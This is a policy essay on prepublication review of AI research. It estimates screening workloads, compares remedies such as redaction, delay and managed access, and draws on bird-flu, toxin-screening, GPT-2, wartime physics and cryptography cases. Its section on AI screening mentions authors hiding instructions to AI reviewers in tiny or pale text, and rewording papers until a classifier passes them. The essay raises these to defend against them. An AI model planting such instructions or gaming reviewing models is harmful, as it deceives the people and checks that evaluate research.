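arXiv received 9,869 submissions across all subjects in September 2016. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) reports 20,569 for September 2024 and 40,363 for September 2026. arXiv also received almost 9,000 support tickets in September 2026, or about 22 for every 100 submissions. AI tools have made papers much quicker to write, and on 1 October 2026 arXiv limited each submitter to two new papers a month while it works out a better policy. Submissions still rose to about 42,000 that month, according to *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (Times Higher Education, 2026).

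The cap applies only to the person who submits a paper. The astronomy blogger telescoper (2026) expects large collaborations to avoid it by having different co-authors submit. A review agency that set a similar quota to limit its staff's workload would face the same workaround.

Only some of these papers concern AI. arXiv's AI category had roughly 45,000 preprints in 2025, or about 3,700 a month, but many relevant papers appear under other headings, such as machine learning, language or computer vision. The agency would also have to read revised versions, because otherwise an author could get a harmless draft cleared and add the important method in version two.

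Code would add far more to review. If the agency watched 100 busy repositories and each received 30 changes a day, it would face 90,000 changes a month.

arXiv could not do this work for the government. It relies on volunteer moderators and, as The Decoder reports, lacks the resources for in-depth quality checks, let alone for judging whether a method will matter in three years.

### A worked example of screening

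Suppose that 10,000 papers arrive each month and 10 of them are important. A reviewer spends half an hour on each paper and flags the suspicious ones. If this first screen catches 90 per cent of the important papers and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the rest, it flags nine important papers and about 500 harmless ones. Each of these papers then gets 20 hours of closer study, though fewer than 2 per cent of them are important.

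For $N$ papers of which $M$ matter, with a share $c$ of the important papers caught and a share $f$ of the harmless ones flagged, the monthly workload is

$$\text{hours} = 0.5N + 20\,[\,cM + f(N - M)\,]$$

This gives about 15,200 hours a month, which is the work of 95 people at 160 hours each. Staff spend roughly 10,000 of those hours on papers that turn out to be harmless. The table shows the results of changing one or two assumptions at a time.

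| Case | Papers a month | Important papers found, of 10 | Flags | Share of flags that are right | Reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 10,000 | 9 | 509 | 1.8% | 95 |
| All of arXiv | 42,000 | 9 | 2,109 | 0.4% | 395 |
| Narrower scope that keeps all 10 | 1,000 | 9 | 59 | 15% | 10 |
| Narrower scope that leaves out 4 of the 10 | 1,000 | 5.4 | 55 | 10% | 10 |
| Screen wrongly flags only 1% | 10,000 | 9 | 109 | 8% | 45 |
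| Screen catches 99% but wrongly flags 10% | 10,000 | 9.9 | 1,009 | 1% | 157 |
| AI does the first reading, equally well | 10,000 | 9 | 509 | 1.8% | 64 |
| AI does the first reading and wrongly flags 1% | 10,000 | 9 | 109 | 8% | 14 |

Narrowing the scope of review saves the most work, but it can exclude important papers. An agency could cut its staff from 95 to 10 and miss nearly half of the papers it was looking for, and its own statistics would not show the loss. If raising the catch rate from 90 to 99 per cent doubled the false alarms, the agency would need 62 more people to find about one more paper a month.

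The calculation so far optimistically assumes that the closer study is always right. Twenty hours is enough to read a paper carefully and run its code on a small model, but not to find out how the method performs at frontier scale. If the closer study recognised 80 per cent of the important papers and mistook 5 per cent of the harmless ones for important, the agency would object to about seven important papers a month and 25 harmless ones, so more than three-quarters of its objections would be mistakes. The NSA challenged 4.5 per cent of the first 200 cryptography papers, and at that rate an AI agency would object to 450 papers a month.

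Ten important papers a month may also be a large overestimate. Gundlach and colleagues found that two changes accounted for most of the measurable progress over about a decade. If only one paper a year mattered, the screen would produce about 6,000 false alarms for each such paper, and one full-time reviewer would need more than 60 years to study them. Reviewers would probably start clearing papers by habit. This is a good reason to plant known important methods among the submissions now and then, as airport security managers do with fake weapons, to check that reviewers are still paying attention.

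### Deadlines and conference season

The staffing figures are monthly averages, but papers do not arrive evenly. The largest machine-learning conferences now receive around 20,000 submissions each, mostly in the last days before the deadline, and many authors post a preprint at about the same time. Suppose the agency has 14 days to clear a paper or go to court, as in the schedule that courts might accept. Reading 20,000 papers and studying the flagged ones would take about 30,000 hours. The 95 reviewers could work 7,600 hours in two weeks, about a quarter of the time needed. Meeting the deadline would take about 375 people, most of whom would have much less to do in a quiet month.

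If the agency's silence counts as permission, the other three-quarters would go out unreviewed, and authors who wanted to avoid review would learn to submit in conference week. Treating silence as refusal would give the agency no reason to hurry, and a court would very likely object. The National Science Foundation tried a compromise in December 1980, in a cryptography grant to Leonard Adleman, another of RSA's inventors. He had to hold back any result that might need classification, but only if the government finished its review within 60 days. When Rivest's grant came up, MIT objected to this clause. It saw no need for a compulsory wait because it already sent its cryptography papers to the NSA when it sent them to other experts for comment. The two sides negotiated different wording.

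A sensible agency would probably release papers that passed the first screen within two or three days and keep the full two weeks for the rest. In the starting case, about 95 per cent of authors would wait only those few days. But the first screen would have to keep that pace during conference week, which would require either many temporary readers or software.

### Who could do the reading

Ninety-five reviewers is not a large number for a government, and the US patent office employs thousands of examiners. But patent examiners mostly judge whether an invention is new, while an AI reviewer has to predict whether a method will still work in a model thousands of times larger. Few people have had the chance to learn how to do this. Scher thinks tens of thousands is a reasonable estimate of the total number of researchers relevant to frontier AI, and that few of them could advance the frontier.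 The companies with the most chips employ the people with the most experience of seeing small experiments fail at large scale.

A reviewer on loan from one of these companies would read rivals' unpublished methods and then return to their employer. They could harm those rivals without copying anything, because knowing that an approach works can save months of experiments. Academics have a milder conflict, because they compete with the authors for jobs, grants and credit for being first. Rules on recusal and a waiting period before rejoining a company would help, but they would also shrink a small pool of reviewers and put off the best candidates. Someone barred from frontier work for two years would miss a great deal in such a fast-moving field.

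Cryptography review avoided the shortage because the NSA already employed many of the world's best cryptographers. The NSA made and broke codes itself, which gave it both the expertise to review papers and a conflict of interest. No government agency is known to train frontier models, so an AI review agency would start with less expertise and less of a conflict. It might gain expertise by building its own models, but that would also increase its conflict of interest, because it would have a use for the methods it was keeping from everyone else.

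An appeals committee like the one the study group designed would be a partial check. Three of its five members came from outside the NSA's control, so the agency could not win an appeal with its own appointees alone. But if authors appealed all 450 objections a month, a committee that spent only two hours on each would need 900 hours a month. It would have to become a permanent tribunal with dozens of members who had the same scarce expertise as the reviewers.

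### Protecting the queue

A review agency would gather the field's unpublished ideas in one place. If 10,000 papers arrive each month and each stays for 14 days, the agency holds about 4,700 at any moment. Most would be of little use to a thief, because their authors are about to publish them anyway. The reviewers' notes would be much more useful, because they would save a foreign intelligence service from having to sort the papers itself. In the starting case, the notes would narrow the 4,700 papers to about 240 flagged ones, and the results of the closer study would show which of those the experts took seriously.

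The collection of blocked papers would be the most valuable, since it would keep growing and experts would have judged every paper in it important. An agency that blocked seven papers a month would hold more than 400 after five years. A single theft could then undo years of withholding and leave the thief ahead of the researchers who had obeyed the rules.

The agency could limit the damage by deleting cleared papers and notes quickly, keeping its computers off the internet, and letting each reviewer open only the papers assigned to them. It could avoid a central queue for the large companies by stationing reviewers there to read papers on the companies' own machines. Scher points out that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has stationed full-time inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. Stationing reviewers on site would not work for the thousands of university groups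 that produce most of the papers.

### Screening by AI

The automated screening of papers and code that Scher suggests could reduce both the workload and the number of people who see secrets. In the starting case, an AI system that did the first reading as well as the human reviewers would cut 31 jobs. The reduction is modest because most of the work is studying false alarms, so making the first reading more accurate matters more than making it faster.

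Scher gives no accuracy figures for such classifiers, and accuracy would be hard to measure. A fair test needs papers newer than the model's training data, because that data discusses the Transformer thousands of times and a current model would flag the 2017 paper from memory. But nobody yet knows which of the newer papers are important. The sample would also be small. Even if the agency had a clean test using the 36 methods in Barnett's catalogue, and the model caught 32, the measured catch rate would be 89 per cent, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 75 to 96 per cent.

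Authors would also adapt. Scher lists three conditions for AI code review that apply equally to papers: people must not be able to trick the model, the model must not be trying to sabotage the review, and it must be good at the task. Some researchers have already hidden instructions to AI reviewers in their preprints, in text too small or pale for a person to notice. Converting each page to an image and reading only what a human would see should stop most of that. It is harder to stop an author from running drafts through a similar model and rewording the paper until the model classifies it as routine. Rivest's grant application got past human experts because its wording was general, though he apparently wasn't trying to evade review.

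Using a frontier laboratory's model to review manuscripts would create a conflict of interest. If the agency sent manuscripts to the laboratory's servers, it would give unpublished training methods to one of the companies best able to use them. The agency would need to run the model on its own machines, under a contract that kept the laboratory from seeing the papers, and check that the model did not review the laboratory's own submissions more leniently than a rival's.

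AI systems could probably help most by running experiments. Reviewers can't easily tell from a paper's text whether an optimizer works, but an AI agent could take the submitted code, train a few small models of increasing size, and measure whether the optimizer's advantage grows with size. If each test cost $200 in computing time, testing all 509 flagged papers would cost about $102,000 a month, much less than 64 expert salaries. The agent would still miss methods that work only at sizes far beyond the test, and it would have to write the code itself when a paper came without any. But it would give the human reviewers experimental measurements, which the NSA's readers never had.

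## What to do with a paper that fails review

When reviewers object to a paper, they have to choose a remedy. There are five main ones, from the mildest to the most severe.

| Remedy | What it protects | What it needs in order to work |
|---|---|---|
| Publish with changes | A few risky details or claims | A cooperative author and a harmful part small enough to rewrite |
| Delay | Everything in the paper, for a while | A date or event that ends the delay, and silence from everyone who has read the paper |
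| Publish with parts removed | The removed parts | A finding that still makes sense without them, and no easy way to work them out |
| Managed access | The removed parts, from everyone except approved readers | An organisation that holds the material, checks applicants and enforces agreements |
| Suppression | The method and the news that it works | Legal power over everyone who knows, for as long as the secret matters |

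Journals have mostly given risky biology papers the mildest treatment. According to *A New Approach to Evaluating the Risk–Benefit Equation*, they have almost always published risky virus papers in full, usually after asking for more detail about safety precautions and often with an editorial on the work's scientific value. These additions may reassure readers, but they don't remove any information that a malicious reader could use.

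The choice of remedy should also depend on how often reviewers are wrong. In the screening example, the agency objected to about 32 papers a month, and about 25 of those objections were mistaken. After a mistaken objection, the author has to do some rewriting if the remedy is a change, wait a few months if it is a delay, or give up publishing the paper if it is suppression.

### The bird-flu papers

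In December 2011 a US advisory board recommended that two groups of virologists publish their results without the key methods. The plan failed within four months, partly for reasons that would also apply to AI papers.

Epstein recounts that H5N1 bird flu had killed more than half of the few people known to have caught it but did not spread from person to person. Two groups funded by the US government, Ron Fouchier's at Erasmus MC and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, studied whether it could start spreading between mammals. They used ferrets, the usual stand-in for people in influenza research. Fouchier's group mutated H5N1 until it passed between ferrets through the air. Kawaoka's group combined an H5N1 surface protein with genes from an H1N1 virus. This hybrid also spread between ferrets but killed none, according to CIDRAP News' *NSABB reverses recommendation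 on H5N1 studies*.

Fouchier announced his result at a conference in Malta in September 2011. The papers went to *Science* and *Nature*, and in October the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), an expert panel that advises the US government, began reviewing them. The board had no legal power over publication. *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics* reports that in December it decided unanimously that the papers should appear only without the information needed to repeat the experiments. Authorised researchers would get the missing details. *A bio-objects approach to biosecurity* gives March 2012 as the planned publication date.

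Both journals agreed in principle, on condition that the US government set up a way to send the full papers to researchers and health officials who needed them, according to Scientific American's *Research on Highly Contagious Avian Flu Now Likely to Be Published*. The government never did. In February 2012 the World Health Organization brought 22 experts together in Geneva, and they concluded that redaction was not viable. The meeting's statement, reproduced in The Poultry Site's *Consensus Reached over H5N1 Research at WHO Meeting* (2012), cites the difficulty of creating such a system quickly under so many national and international laws. A *Nature* editorial quoted by KFF called the system "impossible to set up on any relevant timescale". The experts also learned that bird-flu viruses in the wild already had some of the mutations, which made the results more useful to people monitoring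 outbreaks. Fouchier and Kawaoka were both at the meeting, as CIDRAP News' *WHO H5N1 study group extends moratorium, calls for full publication* (2012) notes, and had an obvious interest in its outcome, but the practical objection didn't depend on their word.

The board met again on 29 and 30 March to consider revised manuscripts, new unpublished data and a classified briefing. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) records a unanimous vote to publish Kawaoka's paper in full, and a 12 to 6 vote to publish the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's paper after some scientific clarifications. The majority thought that neither paper would help anyone misuse the work soon, because the mutations did not seem to produce a virus that was both highly lethal and able to spread through the air. The six dissenters thought that Fouchier's airborne virus appeared to be as harmful as the original.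 They also doubted that the data would help much in the near term, because existing surveillance could not detect a highly transmissible virus before it spread. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper on 2 May, and *Science* published Fouchier's in June, after he obtained his Dutch export licence.

Officially, the board changed its mind because the papers now looked less dangerous. Board member Ken Berns wrote in *One Study, Two Paths* that it also did so because there was no good international way to pass on the details and "no agency was willing to take it on". His account is believable because, in the board's own report, both the majority and the dissenters asked the government for a system of controlled access, and the majority wrote that the need for one had "never been more apparent".

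The plan also lacked a clear legal mechanism. Under NSDD-189, the government could leave the papers open or classify them, and only export law offered an option in between. The government could hardly classify work that the two groups had done in unclassified laboratories. Officials in countries where H5N1 was circulating were among those who most needed the details, so any useful list of recipients would have been long and international.

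In practice, the board's intervention only delayed the papers, which came out in full one to three months after the redacted versions had been due. An agency that wants to be able to redact papers should decide in advance who will hold the removed parts.

### Managed access to AI-designed toxins

A study that *Science* published in October 2025 shows that managed access can be set up. Companies that make DNA to order check each order against known dangerous sequences. Microsoft researchers used openly available AI tools to rewrite ricin, a lethal toxin, into thousands of versions with different sequences but probably much the same shape. In a discussion published by Microsoft, the researchers said the screening software at two large suppliers missed these versions. The team then extended the test to 72 proteins and worked with the suppliers on patches. Around July 2024, once the patches were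 ready, it told other DNA companies about the problem.

The team left sensitive details out of its manuscript, and the journal's peer reviewers asked for them. The two sides settled on a system that Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* describes. The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a nonprofit organisation, holds the material in three tiers:

- the rewritten protein sequences
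- the sequences together with a record of which ones the screening software caught
- the code that produced and tested them

Applicants state who they are, where they work and what they want the material for. A committee of biosecurity experts judges each request, and successful applicants sign an agreement that includes a promise not to disclose the material. Tessa Alexanian of IBBIS said that most people with a recognisable institution and a reason should get access. IBBIS gives rejected applicants its reasons, which they can contest. Microsoft paid for an endowment to keep the system running. The rules provide for declassifying the material when the risk falls and for another organisation to take over if IBBIS closes.

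Unlike the bird-flu papers, this study had a willing host, a budget and written rules before publication. The cuts also left the finding intact, because readers can learn that screening failed, and that the patches improved it, without seeing any toxin sequences.

But the process was slow. Bruce Wittmann of Microsoft recalled that suppliers patched the vulnerability within a week or two and that the team wrote its first paper within a month. The team then spent one and a half to two years working out what to publish and how. Wittmann hopes that other teams can now copy the arrangement. His own team has done so in *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up study of whether screening software can recognise short fragments of the rewritten toxins. The paper's supplementary data are available only through IBBIS.

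Running such a system also takes money. For *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools*, Carter and Butchello (2026) interviewed an unnamed small organisation with very similar data. The organisation expected to spend staff time verifying each user and to need lawyers for the agreements and for export law. National laboratories found this easier because they already had the computers, lawyers and vetting staff.

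The protection is modest because an attacker could rebuild the sequences with the same open tools. Alexanian said only that having the files might make the job easier. A signed agreement also cannot bring back a copied file. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (2026) proposes a stricter design for biological data: approved users send their code to a secure computer and receive only results that have been checked.

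### The staged release of GPT-2

OpenAI tried a form of delay in 2019. In February it announced GPT-2, a language model, but released only the smallest of four versions, which had 124 million parameters. It worried that people would use the largest to mass-produce convincing false news, spam and propaganda. It released a version with 355 million parameters in May, one with 774 million in August and the full model, with about 1.5 billion, in November. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019) explains that the gaps between releases were meant to allow time to analyse risks and benefits as the models grew.

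Other groups caught up well before November. By August, OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and Nvidia had trained a model of the same type about five times as large. But Hugging Face and a team from the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington adopted similar staged releases.

Outside researchers used the extra time to study the model. Readers in a Cornell survey gave text from the full model a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, against 6.72 for the next largest model, and OpenAI treated the small difference as a reason to release the full model. A group at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could adapt the models to write propaganda. In November OpenAI reported no strong evidence of misuse and acknowledged that determined people could replicate such models without a release. Nobody can tell whether the delay prevented any harm,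 because other developers had released larger models by then.

At the time, Peter Eckersley of the Partnership on AI, which included OpenAI, told MIT Technology Review that GPT-2's staged release was a useful experiment because it got researchers to debate publication. But Vanya Cohen, a recent Brown University graduate who had recreated the model, argued that withholding it slowed work on countermeasures more than it slowed replication.

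In its staged release of GPT-2, OpenAI published the paper at the start and withheld only the finished model. Rivals therefore knew immediately that a larger model trained on more text could do many new things. The staged release was never meant to slow AI progress, and it probably did not.

Developers still mostly apply managed access to finished models. Anyone can use a version of Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 3, which predicts protein shapes, through an online service, but Carter and Butchello report that only users with an academic or other noncommercial affiliation can download the weights. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* invites organisations to apply to use its models for biology by describing themselves and their plans. The weights stay on the developer's machines in such a service, so the developer can monitor users and cut them off, but it has no such control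 over a training method that somebody has already read.

### What a reader could rebuild from a redacted AI paper

Suppose that Keller Jordan had written up the Muon optimizer as a paper in 2024 and that a review agency had objected to it. The core of the method is one line:

$$W_{\text{new}} = W - \eta\,U V^{\top}, \qquad \text{where } M = U \Sigma V^{\top}$$

Here $W$ is a grid of the model's numbers, $M$ is a running average of the changes computed from recent training data, and $\eta$ sets the size of each step. The second equation uses a standard method to split a grid into separate directions, and $\Sigma$ lists the strength of each. Muon discards $\Sigma$, so every direction gets equal strength. Jordan's code replaces the exact split with an approximation that needs less computation and takes about a dozen lines.

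The table shows what the agency could do with this paper. The times in it are guesses.

| Treatment | What the public sees | What a skilled outsider could rebuild |
|---|---|---|
| Changes that cut advice on large models | Equation, code and small-scale results | Everything at small scale, and the large-scale settings after more tests |
| Code and settings removed | Equation and results | A working version, probably within days |
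| Equation removed as well | An optimizer that keeps each grid whole is much faster | Possibly the method, after weeks or months of trials |
| Everything removed except the headline | Some optimizer needs half as much compute as Adam | Nothing directly, but the search now looks worthwhile |
| Managed access | The headline | Everything for approved readers, nothing directly for others |
| Six-month delay | Nothing, then everything | Nothing until release |
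| Suppression | Nothing | Nothing, unless somebody leaks or rediscovers the method |

Removing the code would achieve very little, because the approximation is an old technique from numerical analysis. A reader who had never heard of it could still confirm that the idea works by computing the exact split, more slowly, with a standard library function.

Removing the equation would protect more, but readers could still tell from the remaining text where to look. The agency's objection, like a public injunction, would also reveal a little about the method, because readers would know that experts had thought it worth censoring. Just knowing that o1 worked presumably helped DeepSeek match it.

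Carter and Butchello's advice on biological AI tools shows why redaction suits some AI papers better than others. They distinguish a tool's code from its training data and its weights. Publishing the code can be enough for other scientists to judge the work, and the developer can protect the tool by withholding the data or weights. With Muon, the code is the dangerous part, and the weights of the small model trained with it are nearly worthless. A paper on a better training dataset would be easier to redact, because its authors could explain roughly how they built the dataset and withhold the files.

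Managed access is also a problem for training methods because the people with the best reasons to apply are those who train models. IBBIS can give toxin data to the people who improve DNA screening and refuse almost everyone else. An agency that gave Muon to everyone with a legitimate use for it would be giving it to the developers it wanted to slow down, who could then use it in private training runs without leaving an obvious trace. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026), which discusses AI systems that do research by themselves, proposes enforcing tiers of access through computing power, since algorithms and data are easy to copy.

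### How long a delay would need to be

Delay is probably the most practical remedy for a paper on training methods. It withholds the main result as well as the technical details, needs no outside organisation to vet readers, and limits the damage from mistakes. If the agency held 32 papers a month for six months each, its files would grow to 192 papers, about 150 of them harmless, and then stay at that number, whereas an archive of suppressed papers would keep growing.

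*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) includes delayed release as one level of a disclosure scheme. Authors who use it announce immediately that the material exists and why they are withholding it, then release it later. This is reasonable for a safety study whose data could help attackers, but for a method like Muon, the announcement itself would reveal too much.

How long a paper should be held depends on what the delay is for. If a paper describes an attack on a cipher, the hold can end once banks have replaced the cipher. Microsoft's team similarly waited for its patches. No patch exists for faster AI progress, so a hold on a training method has to be long enough to have some effect by itself.

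The earlier example of leading and following developers gives a rough idea of that length. If a developer gets a share $p$ of its progress from published work, and the agency holds a share $b$ of that work for $D$ months, the developer falls behind by

$$s = p\,b\,D$$

With half of the useful papers on hold, $pb$ is 0.10 for the leader and 0.35 for the follower.

| Setback wanted | Hold needed for the follower | Hold needed for the leader |
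|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 2.9 months | 10 months |
| 3 months | 8.6 months | 30 months |
| 6 months | 17 months | 60 months |

The 74-day hold that US courts might accept would set the follower back by 26 days and the leader by about a week. The delay would vary between developers. If a company starts a large training run every six months, a 74-day hold gives a new method about a 40 per cent chance of missing the next run, and the company then has to wait six months for another. A hold would therefore probably need to last six months to a year to matter, and an American court would almost certainly strike down a hold that long if the government imposed it on an ordinary training paper. The government might still be able to delay papers for that long if the researchers had agreed to it in a grant or contract.

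Very long holds on a single paper add little. A method that halves training compute equals only about four and a half to eight months of ordinary progress, so even suppressing that paper permanently could not delay any model by more than that. A six-month hold achieves as much as permanent suppression if the dangerous model is a month away, but it achieves nothing if the model is two years away, because everyone will have the method by then.

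However long the hold lasts, the paper should come out automatically when it expires. Otherwise the agency could keep renewing the hold, as the government can with patent secrecy orders. To get more time, the agency should have to go back to a judge with new evidence. The hold should also end early if somebody else publishes the method or the danger passes.

Authors also need a way to appeal during the hold. The agency could easily copy IBBIS's practice of giving reasons and inviting a reply, since an author already knows what is in the paper and explaining the objection would reveal little. The hearing would have to be private, because a public one would draw attention to the method.

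An author whose paper is on hold also risks losing credit to someone who publishes first. The agency could reduce that risk by posting a hash of each manuscript on the day it arrived. The hash would reveal nothing about the method, but once the paper was published, anyone could use the hash to check that the author had written it by that date.

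## How long a withheld finding stays secret

Withholding a paper slows other developers only until someone leaks the method or finds it independently. In cases where that delay can be estimated, it ranged from less than a day to about 16 years. For recent AI models, the usual lag is two to seven months.

### The physicists of 1939 and 1940

The physicists who kept quiet about nuclear fission, often cited by supporters of withholding research, failed at their first attempt. Weart recounts in *Scientists with a secret* that in early 1939 Leo Szilard, a Hungarian refugee in New York, asked physicists outside the dictatorships to delay publishing work on chain reactions. They would still send papers to journals to establish who had been first, but the journals would not print them yet. Leading American and British physicists agreed. Frédéric Joliot's group in Paris refused, partly because it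 doubted that everyone else would keep to the plan, and partly because an inaccurate American press release had led it to think the main result was already out. In April it published an estimate of how many neutrons each fission releases. The paper prompted German scientists to write to their government, and official research began in both Germany and Britain.

The second attempt, in which the government took no part, went much better. In February 1940 Szilard held back his own paper on reactor design. That spring Enrico Fermi, who thought secrecy absurd, agreed not to publish a measurement of how readily carbon absorbs neutrons. A reactor needs a material that slows neutrons without absorbing many of them, and the measurement showed that graphite, a form of carbon, could be used. By the summer Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin had persuaded journal editors to send fission papers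 to a committee of physicists, which released the harmless ones and withheld the rest. Breit planned to publish the withheld papers eventually, with their original dates.

This was voluntary prepublication review of a whole field, and it had advantages that an AI agency would lack. Nearly all important American physics papers passed through one editor's office, and France was falling to the German army while Breit wrote his letters. Even so, "Radioactive Element 93", which described the first step towards making plutonium, appeared in the *Physical Review* in June 1940. Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson, who wrote it, had not noticed the connection with fission.

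The most famous success of withholding a finding is Fermi's carbon measurement, which Mark and Scher cite from a 2002 history of classification. The German physicist Walther Bothe measured carbon incorrectly in January 1941, and Germany turned to heavy water instead. Weart thought that publishing Fermi's figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war.

*Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II* (Park, Herzele and Koeth, 2024) makes this a much weaker example by recalculating the wartime measurements with modern data. Pure carbon has a neutron absorption of 3.2 millibarns, where lower is better. The graphite used to complete the first American reactor measured 4.1, and the best German graphite 7.7. Bothe was wrong about carbon but right that German graphite was impractical, because it contained too much boron. The Americans succeeded after they found unusually pure petroleum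 coke, the raw material for graphite, in Pennsylvania. Germany had lost its American supply of coke in January 1940 and needed what it had for steel. Fermi's 1940 figure of 3.0 was probably a lucky error, since a repeat of the experiment in 1942 gave 4.9.

The Germans also found most of the missing explanation themselves. In April 1941, about a year after Fermi's measurement, Wilhelm Hanle detected boron in the graphite Bothe had used. Bothe apparently never heard of it directly, because the German army circulated reports only to those it thought needed them. In its review of February 1942, the army mentioned the boron but judged purer graphite practically impossible to make. If Park and colleagues are right, the Germans would have learned from Fermi's figure that carbon could work, but not where to get carbon that was pure enough. Secrecy may have kept them from looking harder in 1940, when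 they had more time, but it probably did not decide the outcome.

Other wartime evidence suggests that physicists rediscover ideas easily but do not always use them. According to *Secrecy, simultaneous discovery, and the theory of nuclear reactors*, French, German, Soviet and American physicists independently worked out the same basic formula of reactor theory at least six times. Only the French group and Fermi's group combined it with experiments, and most of the others ignored it.

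Silence about a subject can also reveal that secret work is under way. JF Ptak Science Books quotes the Soviet physicist Igor Golovin as saying that the lack of any American response to a Soviet fission discovery helped convince the Soviets that the United States was building a bomb. According to Physics Today, many of the scientists who had built the American bomb argued after the war that there was "no secret to be kept". The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949, four years after Hiroshima, but it had spies inside the American project, so nobody can say how long it would have taken without them.

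### Two secrets in cryptography

Ralph Merkle's paper on software encryption, which Xerox withheld after the NSA reportedly objected, had almost no chance of staying secret. Xerox had already distributed it for several months without conditions, according to *Merkle's "A Software Encryption Function" now published and available* (Gilmore, 1989). On 13 July Merkle phoned John Gilmore to say Xerox would not let him submit the paper to a journal. Gilmore announced the same day that he would sell copies for $10, and about 20 minutes later he posted the text online. He pointed out that export controls did not cover published information, so publishing the paper had made it legal to send abroad.

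Merkle had not asked Gilmore to release the paper. Markoff reports that Merkle wrote to the computer sites that had received it, saying he disagreed with the release. Gilmore could not face criminal charges, and Xerox did not plan to sue. A version of the work, *Fast Software Encryption Functions* (Merkle, 1990), appeared at a leading cryptography conference the year after the release.

In the same paper, Merkle complained that the designers of the Data Encryption Standard, the US government's cipher from the 1970s, had never explained how they chose its internal tables. One reason was that IBM's designers had known since 1974 of a powerful attack, now called differential cryptanalysis, and had built the tables to resist it. IBM kept quiet after discussions with the NSA. This secret lasted far longer, 16 years, until Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published the attack in 1990 after finding it independently.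 They soon used it against two of Merkle's designs, which he could hardly have tested against it while it was secret.

The difference between the two cases probably comes from how many people knew the secret and how many others were working in the field. Dozens of people may have had copies of Merkle's paper by the summer of 1989. In 1974 only a few people at IBM and the NSA knew about the attack, and academic cryptography barely existed. Many thousands of people work on the same problems in AI, so a 16-year secret about training methods is very unlikely. This evidence may be skewed, though, because a secret that nobody has rediscovered or leaked cannot appear in a list like this one.

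### How far behind the open models are

OpenAI released its first reasoning models on 12 September 2024 (Epoch AI) without publishing the training method. DeepSeek described a comparable method when it released R1 in January 2025. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, puts the gap at 130 days.

The 130 days do not measure how long it takes to rediscover such a method from nothing. OpenAI must have had its method for some time before September, so the method had been secret for longer than 130 days. DeepSeek did not start from nothing either, since it had published the learning algorithm behind R1 in February 2024, before o1 existed.

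Two models released in 2026 were closer together. Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November. Its score on a broad index of AI abilities matched that of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, which had come out 64 days earlier. Raschka compared scores, not methods, so Moonshot may have reached the same level differently, for instance by using other techniques or training on another model's answers.

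Several organisations have measured the lag more generally. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) compares models on a combined index. Mozilla, which advocates open models, estimates the lag in *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) from the length of tasks that models can complete. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* estimates it for cyber abilities, as does a British government institute whose findings Semafor reports in *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026).

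| What the estimate compares | Date | Lag of open models |
|---|---|---|
| Overall ability (Epoch AI) | October 2025 | 3 months |
| Overall ability (Epoch AI) | May 2026 | 4 months |
| Length of tasks (Mozilla) | September 2026 | 4.4 months |
| Cyber abilities, British institute (Semafor) | August 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Cyber abilities (Barry) | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
| Best Chinese open model (Raschka) | 3 December 2026 | 93 days |
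| Best US open model (Raschka) | 3 December 2026 | 177 days |

All of these figures compare finished, publicly available models. The table may overstate how long a method stayed secret, because a follower who learns it within weeks may still need months to find chips and train a model. It may also understate it, since a company may have used the method privately for half a year before releasing anything. The figures are a rough guide to how long a lead lasts when the leader publishes very little. They also show that the best open American model is about three months behind the best Chinese one, so an American rule that slowed open developers would fall on those who are already behind.

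### How secrets get out

Researchers in different places read the same papers and run into the same obstacles, so they often find the same solution. Staff also change employers. If 50 people at a company know a method and one in ten leaves each year, one leaves about every ten weeks. California, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based, generally does not enforce contracts that forbid people to join a rival. The law can stop departing staff from taking documents, but they still remember which experiments failed.

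Rivals also benefit from knowing that something is possible. Hiroshima showed that an atomic bomb would work, which was the most useful fact about it, and o1 did the same for reasoning models. A rival who knows a method exists can justify spending more on the search and will not give up after a few failures. Finally, someone abroad can publish the method, whatever the law at home. In the case of the hydrogen-bomb article, a letter in a local newspaper was enough to end the secrecy.

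A simple model shows how these combine. Suppose $n$ groups could find a withheld method, each would need $m$ months on average if it worked alone, and the chance of success is the same every month. The average time until one of them finds it, and the chance that none has found it after $t$ months, are

$$T = \frac{m}{n}, \qquad P(\text{still secret}) = e^{-t/T}$$

The numbers in the table are illustrative.

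| Situation | Groups | Months each would need | Average time to first rediscovery | Still secret after six months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 10 | 60 | 6 months | 37% |
| Rivals know it works and search twice as fast | 10 | 30 | 3 months | 14% |
| An agreement stops half of the groups | 5 | 60 | 12 months | 61% |
| AI makes every search ten times faster | 10 | 6 | 18 days | Almost never |
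| Both the agreement and the faster search | 5 | 6 | 36 days | Under 1% |

A method that would take any one group five years to rediscover can stay secret for only six months when ten groups are looking. This estimate ignores leaks, which would shorten the time. It also treats the groups as independent, although in practice they share ideas and may all get stuck on the same mistake. The first group to rediscover a method may also keep it secret, so that only a few companies know it.

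### Publication in China

Chinese laboratories still release many of their best models openly. Webster (2026) notes that observers have predicted a crackdown ever since DeepSeek released R1, "yet the open releases have kept coming". In July 2026 President Xi Jinping called for encouraging open source. The Jamestown Foundation, a US think tank, explains that open weights also serve Beijing's security aims because government and military users can run the models offline on classified data, and no foreign supplier can cut them off.

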